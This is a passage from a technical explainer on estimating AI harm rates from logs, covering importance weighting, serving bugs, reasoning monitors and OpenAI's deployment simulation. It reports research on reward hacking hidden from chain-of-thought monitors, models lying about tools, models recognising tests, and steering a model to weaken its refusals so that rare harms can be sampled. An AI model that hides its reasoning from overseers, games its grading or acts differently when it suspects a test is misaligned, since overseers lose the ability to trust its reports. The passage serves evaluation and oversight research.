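The equivalent for truncation is to save the sampling mask, which lists the tokens that survived top-k and top-p at each position, and have the trainer rescale its probabilities over those tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing two rules for overlong answers, excluding them or counting them as failures. The choice of rule hardly affected how random the model became when sampling was untruncated, but with truncation one rule made the model less random and the other made it more random. Importance weights left 98%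 of this difference, because the weight for a surviving token is the share of probability that truncation kept, which averaged 0.99. Rescaling over the surviving tokens removed nearly all of the difference.

The same correction raised accuracy in a nine-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch. Accuracy started at 78.7%, and after ten more steps it was 84.2% with the correction and 75.3% without it. The researchers note that part of the gain may be recovery from the earlier damage.

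Researchers used the trainer's scores to recalculate the list of tokens eligible for sampling instead of storing the original list, and about 0.06% of the sampled tokens were missing from the recalculated list. They added those tokens back. Without this correction, an evaluator would assign them a propensity of zero. If such tokens occur independently, about 45% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one. A log should therefore store the original list.

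### What this means for estimates of harm

The clearest lesson for evaluation is that a probability recalculated by another engine isn't the propensity. An analyst who scores an old log with training software makes the same mistake as a trainer that recalculates. The target policy is the new model as users will encounter it, so the probabilities in the numerator should come from the engine and settings that will serve those users. If the analyst recalculates both probabilities with one engine, some of the errors may cancel, but the training experiments don't measure how many.

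Small gaps in token probabilities can still matter for a whole response, because its weight multiplies them across tokens. *Stale but Stable* reports that a divergence of about 0.001 remains between the trainer's probabilities and the sampler's when truncation is off. If this is an average per token and the errors are small and independent, the weight of a 1,000-token response would typically be wrong by a factor of about four.

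An evaluator can measure this by scoring a sample of logged responses with both engines and adding up the log-probability differences over each response. A total of 0.7 means the weight is wrong by a factor of two. Batch averages are less informative. In the VeXact experiments with recalculated probabilities, the usual divergence measures stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

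The weight-based remedies for training are poorly suited to estimating harm. Capping or masking biases the estimate downwards, and weighting tokens one at a time doesn't describe whole responses. Keeping the sampling mask, replaying the routing and using the same engine are more useful because they make the probabilities more accurate.

The training collapses don't show how large the error in a harm estimate would be. In training, each distorted update changes the model that produces the next batch, so small errors can build up over hundreds of steps, while an evaluation uses a fixed log once. The experiments also used mathematical tasks, and none compared an estimated harm rate with a measured one.

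### Sampling from an unsafe model on purpose

When the evaluator controls both models, importance weights can make it possible to measure rare harms with far fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why a few samples are not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

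| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, called the proposal, and weight the results to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully.

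This is IPS with the proposal as the logging policy. Each harmful answer has a weight of p / q, where p is the original model's probability of the whole answer and q is the proposal's. If half of the proposal's answers were harmful, those answers would need an average weight of 0.0002 to give an estimated rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers, the estimate would use about 250 harmful ones.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the harm rate, so a single sample would be enough to calculate it. Building this proposal requires already knowing the harm rate, so Angell and colleagues approximate it. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse.

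Two further adjustments keep the proposal close to the original. At each token, the proposal can mix the unsafe model's probabilities with the original's, which guarantees that it can produce anything the original can. It can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. From then on, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. Long responses are hard to evaluate from ordinary logs because the weights multiply from token to token, and the switch limits this. The researchers use 10% of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point, then apply the same settings to every request.

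Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all the tests, which also covered flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

The comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. It excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harm, and even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a harm rate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of ordinary samples. A harmless-looking rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of how the model will answer other users.

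The method needs exact probabilities from both models because any error in p or q carries into the weight. The value of q must be for the mixture that actually produced the answer, after every sampling step, and the value of p must be for the settings whose harm rate the evaluator wants to know. In the two-token case, confusing temperature 1 with temperature 0.5 would again change the result 8.2-fold. If the evaluator left top-p on while sampling from the proposal, support would no longer be guaranteed.

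The technique also requires access to the model's internal activations, so outside evaluators can't apply it to a model they can reach only through an interface that returns text. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

For such models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that searches over prompts instead of reweighting answers. RareTrap uses a second, open model to turn random numbers into prompts, so the probability of each prompt is known. It sends the prompts to the target model, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth and a fifth of the final prompts cross the chosen threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or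 0.02%.

This method needs no token probabilities and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, measuring extremely long responses and, for the open models, endless repetition. Both behaviours have a natural scale, which the method needs to approach the threshold in steps. A harm that is either present or absent has no intermediate steps unless a judge can grade partial harm.

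The two methods measure different things. RareTrap estimates how often its artificial prompts lead to extreme behaviour, and its developers say the results do not estimate how common that behaviour is in deployment. It also uses greedy decoding throughout, so it would miss harmful answers that a model gives to the same prompt only once in thousands of samples.

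## Prompts, versions and grading rules that differ from the record

A language model's token probabilities depend on everything in its context, including standing instructions, notes about the user and the results of earlier tool calls. An analyst who recalculates the probabilities from a transcript will get the wrong propensities if the transcript differs from what the model received. Transcripts often leave out part of this context and may include text that was never in it.

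### Hidden and changing instructions

Developers usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent. The line limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the line, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent's code worse. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. The company later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

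The line took effect the day a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, launched. An evaluator who had only the conversations would probably have blamed the new model for the weaker code. Records from the older Opus 4.6, which received the same line, could have shown that the prompt was responsible. The line could also have distorted a safety estimate. Agents often explain their next step in the text between tool calls, so a monitor that searches this text for warning signs would have found fewer of them, even if the agent's actions were just as risky.

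Suppose the invented assistant's operator began with a cautious system prompt and relaxed it halfway through the log. The assistant acted on 2% of risky requests under the first prompt and 18% under the second. With 5,000 risky requests in each half, the log again contains 1,000 actions on risky requests and 200 harms. If the operator saved only the second prompt, an analyst who reran the old model would get a propensity of 0.18 for every risky request. Each harmful record would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.18, or 2.8, and IPS would give a harm rate of 0.56% instead of 1%. Counting actions by date would reveal the error, because a propensity of 0.18 implies 900 actions in the first half of the log, and the assistant took only 100.

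### One model name, several systems

The prompt change was one of three that affected Claude Code that spring. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long delays made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained. Between those dates, a separate update introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. A log of Opus 4.6 would have contained five configurations under the same model name.

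| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Bug deleting earlier reasoning | Length limit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | No | No |
| March 4 to March 25 | Medium | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Yes | No |
| April 7 to April 9 | High | Yes | No |
| April 10 to April 15 | High | No | No |
| April 16 to April 19 | High | No | Yes |
| From April 20 | High | No | No |

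A record's date isn't enough to identify its configuration. Users could choose their own effort level, and those who raised it may have had harder tasks. The bug fix came in a new version of the program, so people who hadn't updated may still have had the bug after April 10.

Anthropic found the problems hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback because each change affected different users at different times. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A harm rate averaged over the whole period would likewise mix different configurations and might not be accurate for any of them.

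A model name can also cover several products. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports evaluations for two versions of Grok 4, one in consumer apps and one that businesses use through a programming interface (API). An evaluator whose log is labeled only "Grok 4" might compare the harm rate in that log with the results for the wrong version.

Published labels can be wrong too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9, and two days later the company corrected the model name on figures in three sections from Mythos to Fable. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench test, from maximum to high. Anyone who used the first version to set up a comparison could have chosen the wrong model or effort level.

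### Context that the model no longer had

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can see why it made earlier changes. The March 26 update was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost its reasoning about the current task. Users reported that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

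A log might still contain reasoning that was deleted from the agent's context. For example, an agent might write that a folder holds the only copy of some data, lose that note from its context, and later delete the folder. Anyone reading the full transcript would conclude that the agent had knowingly ignored the danger. An analyst who recalculated the propensity with the note in the context might get 0.001 for the deletion, when the true probability without the note was 0.05. The record's weight would then be 50 times too large, and the estimate would overstate harm.

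Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Because the bug changed the history, the servers could no longer reuse text they had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Logging how much text the servers reused for each request would probably have shown the change.

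Some agents replace older turns with a summary when a conversation becomes too long. If the log keeps the original turns, an evaluator may blame the agent for ignoring an instruction that the summary left out. If the log keeps only the summary, a deletion that the user had approved may look unauthorised.

Memory causes a similar problem when an assistant saves notes from one conversation and reads them in the next. Suppose the assistant has saved a note that the user doesn't want to confirm deletions. It then deletes a folder without asking, and the log of that conversation doesn't include the note. If an evaluator gives the same conversation to a new model without the note, the new model may ask first and look safer than it would be in use. The note is also an unrecorded confounder if people who turn off confirmations tend to make riskier requests.

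### Missing reasoning

A log may contain the model's actions and answers but not the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or only a summary of it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read a programming agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. An evaluator comparing two equally dishonest agents would therefore tend to find less cheating by the one whose log lacked its reasoning.

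Even complete reasoning text may leave out what influenced the model. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a full and accurate account. It claims only that Mythos Preview probably can't do complex step-by-step reasoning about something without mentioning it in the text. If so, the text is more useful for detecting elaborate plans than simple misbehaviour, which may need no written reasoning.

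### Faults in the serving software

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers changed the output of several Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
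- A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted the generation of tokens. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, disrupted top-k sampling in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to the software company Rootly, the compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token. Suppose a model's first token is either a refusal, with probability 0.999, or the start of a harmful answer, with probability 0.001. If the fault removes the refusal token in 1% of cases, the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, but the log still lists the harmful token's propensity as 0.001. An analyst using the log to estimate the same model's harm rate on repaired servers would give every record a weight of 1, because the logged propensities match the repaired model's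 probabilities. The estimate would therefore be 1.1%, 11 times the true rate.

Counting tokens would reveal the fault, because a log of 100,000 answers would contain about 1,100 harmful tokens instead of the expected 100. Real models have many tokens to choose from, and the next most likely one is often harmless, so the effect would usually be much smaller. The fault could also make a model look safer than it is, if it removed a token that would have started a harmful answer.

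*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of the routing error, describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Faulty records therefore cluster within conversations, and an evaluator who treated every turn as independent would calculate too small a margin of error.

An evaluator can remove faulty records afterwards only by knowing which ones they are. Anthropic named Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as the affected models in the incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) on September 9, and added Opus 3 three days later. Its later account also listed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so an evaluator who had relied on the first notice would have kept those two models' faulty records from August. If the log had recorded the server and software version for each request, the evaluator could have removed the faulty records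 without relying on dates.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. More detailed logs would not fully solve this problem if the people investigating a fault couldn't read them.

### When training penalises the reasoning

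The record of how a model was trained can also be wrong. Many developers who use reinforcement learning try to keep the model's written reasoning from the grader that scores its attempts, because a model can avoid a penalty for dishonest reasoning by leaving the dishonest part out instead of behaving honestly.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share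 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An evaluator who relied on the reasoning would have seen an improvement. If h is the rate of reward hacking and s is the share of hacks that the model doesn't mention, the rate that a reader can find in the reasoning is

visible rate = h · (1 − s)

Suppose a sample of attempts at the start of training contained 1,000 hacks, and that the number then rose by 26%, matching the increase in suspicious solutions.

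| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |

The number of mentioned hacks falls by 10% while the total rises. An evaluator who counted hacking terms would have seen a fall of 61%. The figures can differ because a model may mention a hack fewer times without leaving it out.

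Correcting the estimate requires measuring the silent share again, using evidence from the solutions themselves. Knowing the share at the start would not have been enough, because an evaluator who divided the 801 visible hacks by 0.888 would get about 900 and still conclude that hacking had declined.

In a comparable run, after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although the size of the effect could differ in a larger run.

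Anthropic found that an error had let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered graphical interface use, office tasks, and some science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausibly made Mythos Preview better at reasoning without revealing its thoughts, or at keeping secrets. OpenAI scanned past training runs and found that graders had also read the reasoning of some of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

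*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that simple checks could have caught the larger error, such as reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 4,000. But a separate accident exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, and this check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

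A second check can cover many more episodes. Engineers change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and score it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning is influencing the reward. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a fairly reliable process a couple of weeks, though it acknowledges that it is guessing about how Anthropic works internally.

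Redwood Research suspects that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It also points out that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning to argue that its models are safe. The accidents would matter more to an evaluator who estimated harm mainly by reading the models' reasoning.

The effects of a model's training can also spread through its logs to later models. Anthropic says that it used transcripts from previous models early in Mythos Preview's training, and that those models had learned from older ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to leave harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer who trains a model on logs needs to know how the model that produced them was trained, as well as how it was run.

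### Changes in the grading rules

A harm rate also depends on the instructions given to the judge that decides what counts as harm. Suppose users can reverse half of all harms, and halfway through the log the assistant's operator tells the judge to count only the harms users can't reverse. The judge records 100 harms in the first half of the log and 50 in the second. With correct propensities, IPS gives 0.75%, but the new assistant's harm rate is 1% under the first definition and 0.5% under the second.

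A prompt in the transcript can change a judge's verdict even if the judge's instructions stay the same. Anthropic's training monitor detected about 90% of the realistic reward hacks it was tested on. It missed one because the transcript contained an inoculation prompt, a training instruction that permits a certain kind of cheating so that the model doesn't generalise from it to other misbehaviour. An evaluator who compared alerts from runs with and without such prompts could conclude that the model's behaviour had changed when only its permissions had.

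### What to store for each run

| What to store | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact input tokens for every model call, including the system prompt, memory and any summary | Recalculating propensities from a prompt or history that the model didn't receive |
| An identifier for the model's weights, and the product in which it ran | Combining different systems that share a name |
| The version of the agent program, and any experiments active in the session | Assigning a bug to the wrong records because some users updated late |
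| The effort level and sampling settings that the server applied | Missing a changed default or a setting that the server filled in |
| The sampled tokens, their final probabilities and the sampling mask | Calculating importance weights from the wrong probabilities |
| The server, type of chip and software version | Being unable to remove records affected by a serving fault |
| The full reasoning, with a note of anything later removed | Counting less misbehaviour because the evidence is missing |
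| The action the model chose, and the action after any filter | Using the propensity of an action that a guard changed |
| Tool calls, their results and the state of the files they used | Replaying a run in a different environment |
| The judge's version, instructions and exact input | Mistaking a change in grading for a change in behaviour, or training on reasoning by accident |
| The time of each event, and a separate count of all runs | Missing mid-period changes and deleted records |

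Storing all of this takes space and creates a privacy risk. The operator can store a long system prompt once and keep only its hash, a short code calculated from the text, with each run. Any change to the prompt changes the hash, so an evaluator can find when the prompt changed without reading the conversations. But a hash can't be turned back into a prompt, so the operator also has to keep every old version.

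OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for some of the items in the table. Its conventions for generative AI, in the versions published in 2025, have separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that answered. They also have fields for temperature, top-p and top-k, but these record what was requested, so they can be empty if the server sets the values. They include fields for system instructions and messages, but under the conventions software should not record these by default, partly because they may contain sensitive information. An operator who keeps the default settings would therefore not log the prompt. The conventions have no standard field for the probability of each sampled token or for the sampling mask.

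The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use, and companies generally have to keep them for at least six months. The Act lists in detail what to record only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. It does not specifically require logs to include prompts, sampling settings or propensities.

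These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many general-purpose assistants and programming agents fall outside the high-risk category, so their operators will keep the records an evaluator needs only if they choose to.

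## Replaying deployment transcripts to forecast how a new model will behave

An evaluator who can run the new model can have it answer the logged prompts and have a judge score the answers, instead of reweighting the old model's responses. Evaluators of agents mostly do this, because reweighting becomes unreliable on long runs. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text game. When the target agent acted at random half the time, the importance weights of whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so a single run could determine the estimate.

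Call the part of a conversation or agent run that comes before the response the prefix. The replay estimate is then

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ, aᵢ′), with each aᵢ′ drawn from π(· | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a logged prefix, aᵢ′ is the new model's response to it, and h is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no propensity, so a wrong logged probability can't bias it. Missing support is no obstacle either. If the old assistant always asked first on 10,000 risky requests, a replay would still show the new assistant choosing to act on about 5,000 of them.

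However, the log doesn't contain the results of those 5,000 actions. A judge can recognise a false claim or a dangerous instruction from the response alone, but if an agent deletes a folder, the replay needs some way to supply the result of the deletion.

The prefixes also have to be complete and representative of what users will send, and the new model has to run with the settings and tools it will have after release.

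### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
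4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The team tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 categories of misbehaviour. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which they measured over two weeks starting a week after release. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect.

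They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first, which OpenAI already used in its safety reports, tests each model on real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

Across the three new releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers on the test, so it predicted no change. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

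The method was less successful at forecasting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5 both for the simulation and for assuming the rates would not change. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

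Williams and colleagues point out that in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than assuming no change did. But the error from assuming no change is the size of the change, so this comparison selects the categories where that assumption does worst. A developer can't select those categories before release. However, a developer who assumes no change can never predict an increase, and the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

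The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
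| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Nine of the 20 forecasts were too low by a factor of more than 1.5, and none was too high by that much. A developer with a fixed limit on harm would therefore need a safety margin larger than the typical error of a factor of 1.5.

### Why the largest forecast failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was a fall to 1.7, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate.

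A forecast like this can fail because the replay differs from the live product or because users send the new model different conversations. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the forecast, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its actual rate. Then

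r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first factor on the right is the environment error, since the model and the source of the prefixes are the same and only the conditions differ. The second is the prefix error. If the actual rate were 40, the rate from replaying the model's own prefixes were 10, and the forecast were 5, the environment error would be 4 and the prefix error 2. The two errors can also cancel, since with a forecast of 20 instead of 5, the prefix error would be one half and the overall error only 2.

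The environment error accounted for most of the largest misses, including calculator hacking. Without it, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. Such differences especially affect tool misuse, because it depends on how the software offers the tool to the model.

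The factor of 2.5 may be too optimistic, because the team measured the prefix error inside the same flawed environment. If the replay almost never produces calculator hacking, it will give a rate near zero on both sets of prefixes, and their ratio will be a poor measure of how the prefixes matter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a release that added major new abilities.

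This calculation requires the new model's own conversations, so a developer can do it only after release. Before release, the developer can replay the old model on prefixes from its own conversations and compare the simulated rate with the known one. For harassment, this replay gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6, when the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54, closer to the actual 63.4. But for sexual content, the same adjustment lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the actual 110. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding categories where the replay is unreliable than for correcting its forecasts.

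### A mistyped rate and other gaps in the data

When Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, they entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Fabricated facts are statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The mistake made the assumption that the rate would stay the same look much less accurate than it was, because GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3.

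The effect on the overall result follows from the scoring rule, which measures how surprising the actual counts would be if a forecast were correct. For rare events, the difference in score between the simulation's forecast p and the old model's rate b is approximately

q · ln(b / p) + p − b

where q is the actual rate. A positive number means that the simulation did worse. For fabricated facts, p is 127.2 and q is 322.3 per 100,000. With b mistyped as 74, the difference is about −121 per 100,000, and with the correct 267.7 it is about +99. Spread over 20 categories, the correction adds 11 to the average. The published average went from −7.8 to +3.2 per 100,000, so this one number accounts for the whole shift from a small advantage to a small disadvantage. Neither average was statistically significant.

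The team found the error after seeing the outcomes and reported the less favourable result. They also corrected a programming error that had weakened the estimates from the difficult prompts. After this correction, the simulation beat those estimates in six of the nine categories, down from eight.

After GPT-5.4 came out, the team improved the replay software and made new forecasts, which are the ones it tested. It registered them on April 20, 2026, about six weeks after the release and one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protects the comparison against hindsight, but the comparison doesn't show how well the method would have informed the decision to release the model.

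The data also leave out much of what people do with the models. The team used conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, business accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex. The check after release applies the same exclusions. Suppose the included conversations made up 80% of all use and had a harm rate of 200 per 100,000, while the other 20% had a rate of 1,000. The overall rate would be 360, but the check would measure 200, and the forecast could match it.

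Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent prefixes. This might have helped with GPT-5.4, whose forecast used prefixes ending on January 31 to predict a period that began on March 12. But OpenAI also updated its system prompts during the deployments, so a rate could have changed because of new instructions rather than different user behavior. Replaying one model with one fixed prompt on each week's prefixes would separate these effects, provided the log contains everything else the model received.

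### Rare harms and outside evaluators

Replay can find only misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting, as Angell and colleagues did, can estimate lower rates on a given prompt, but only if someone already has the prompt.

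New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to count than known ones because nobody has written a grading prompt for them. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automatic search would have found it in a simulated deployment before that release. The team found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If their search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times, any new kind is unlikely to have occurred more than about three times in 100,000 responses. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

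Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 64% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Outside evaluators usually can't read the model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for deception and similar categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

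### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast, and restoring every file, website and database to its earlier state is often impossible. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tool results.

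They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, all with a complete copy of the code at the time. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 took its place in the replay, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- The original run, so that it could return the real result if GPT-5.5 made the same call.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands.
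- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other runs.
- Access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

To measure realism, the team showed a judge the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

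The judge could recognise a poor simulation, since it was right 88% of the time without the aids. But it was also a version of GPT-5.4, so it may have missed mistakes typical of the simulator. The team adjusted the instructions for both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds, and a different judge might do better. The test also covered only runs with a complete copy of the code, which are the easiest to reconstruct.

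An average of 49.5% can also hide rare failures. If the tool results were obviously fake in 1% of runs, the average would fall by only half a percentage point, but those could be the unusual runs in which an agent does something dangerous. A more direct test is whether the replay reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, the rates matched the real ones just within the margins of error.

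Unrealistic tools can also change how a model behaves by revealing that it is being tested. In the chat experiments, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. According to a reply in a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, some of the remaining suspicion comes from tool errors and other surprises, which also occur in real use. A replay without simulated tools would contain fewer such surprises, so the model might be less suspicious than it is in deployment.

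### When the new model takes a different path

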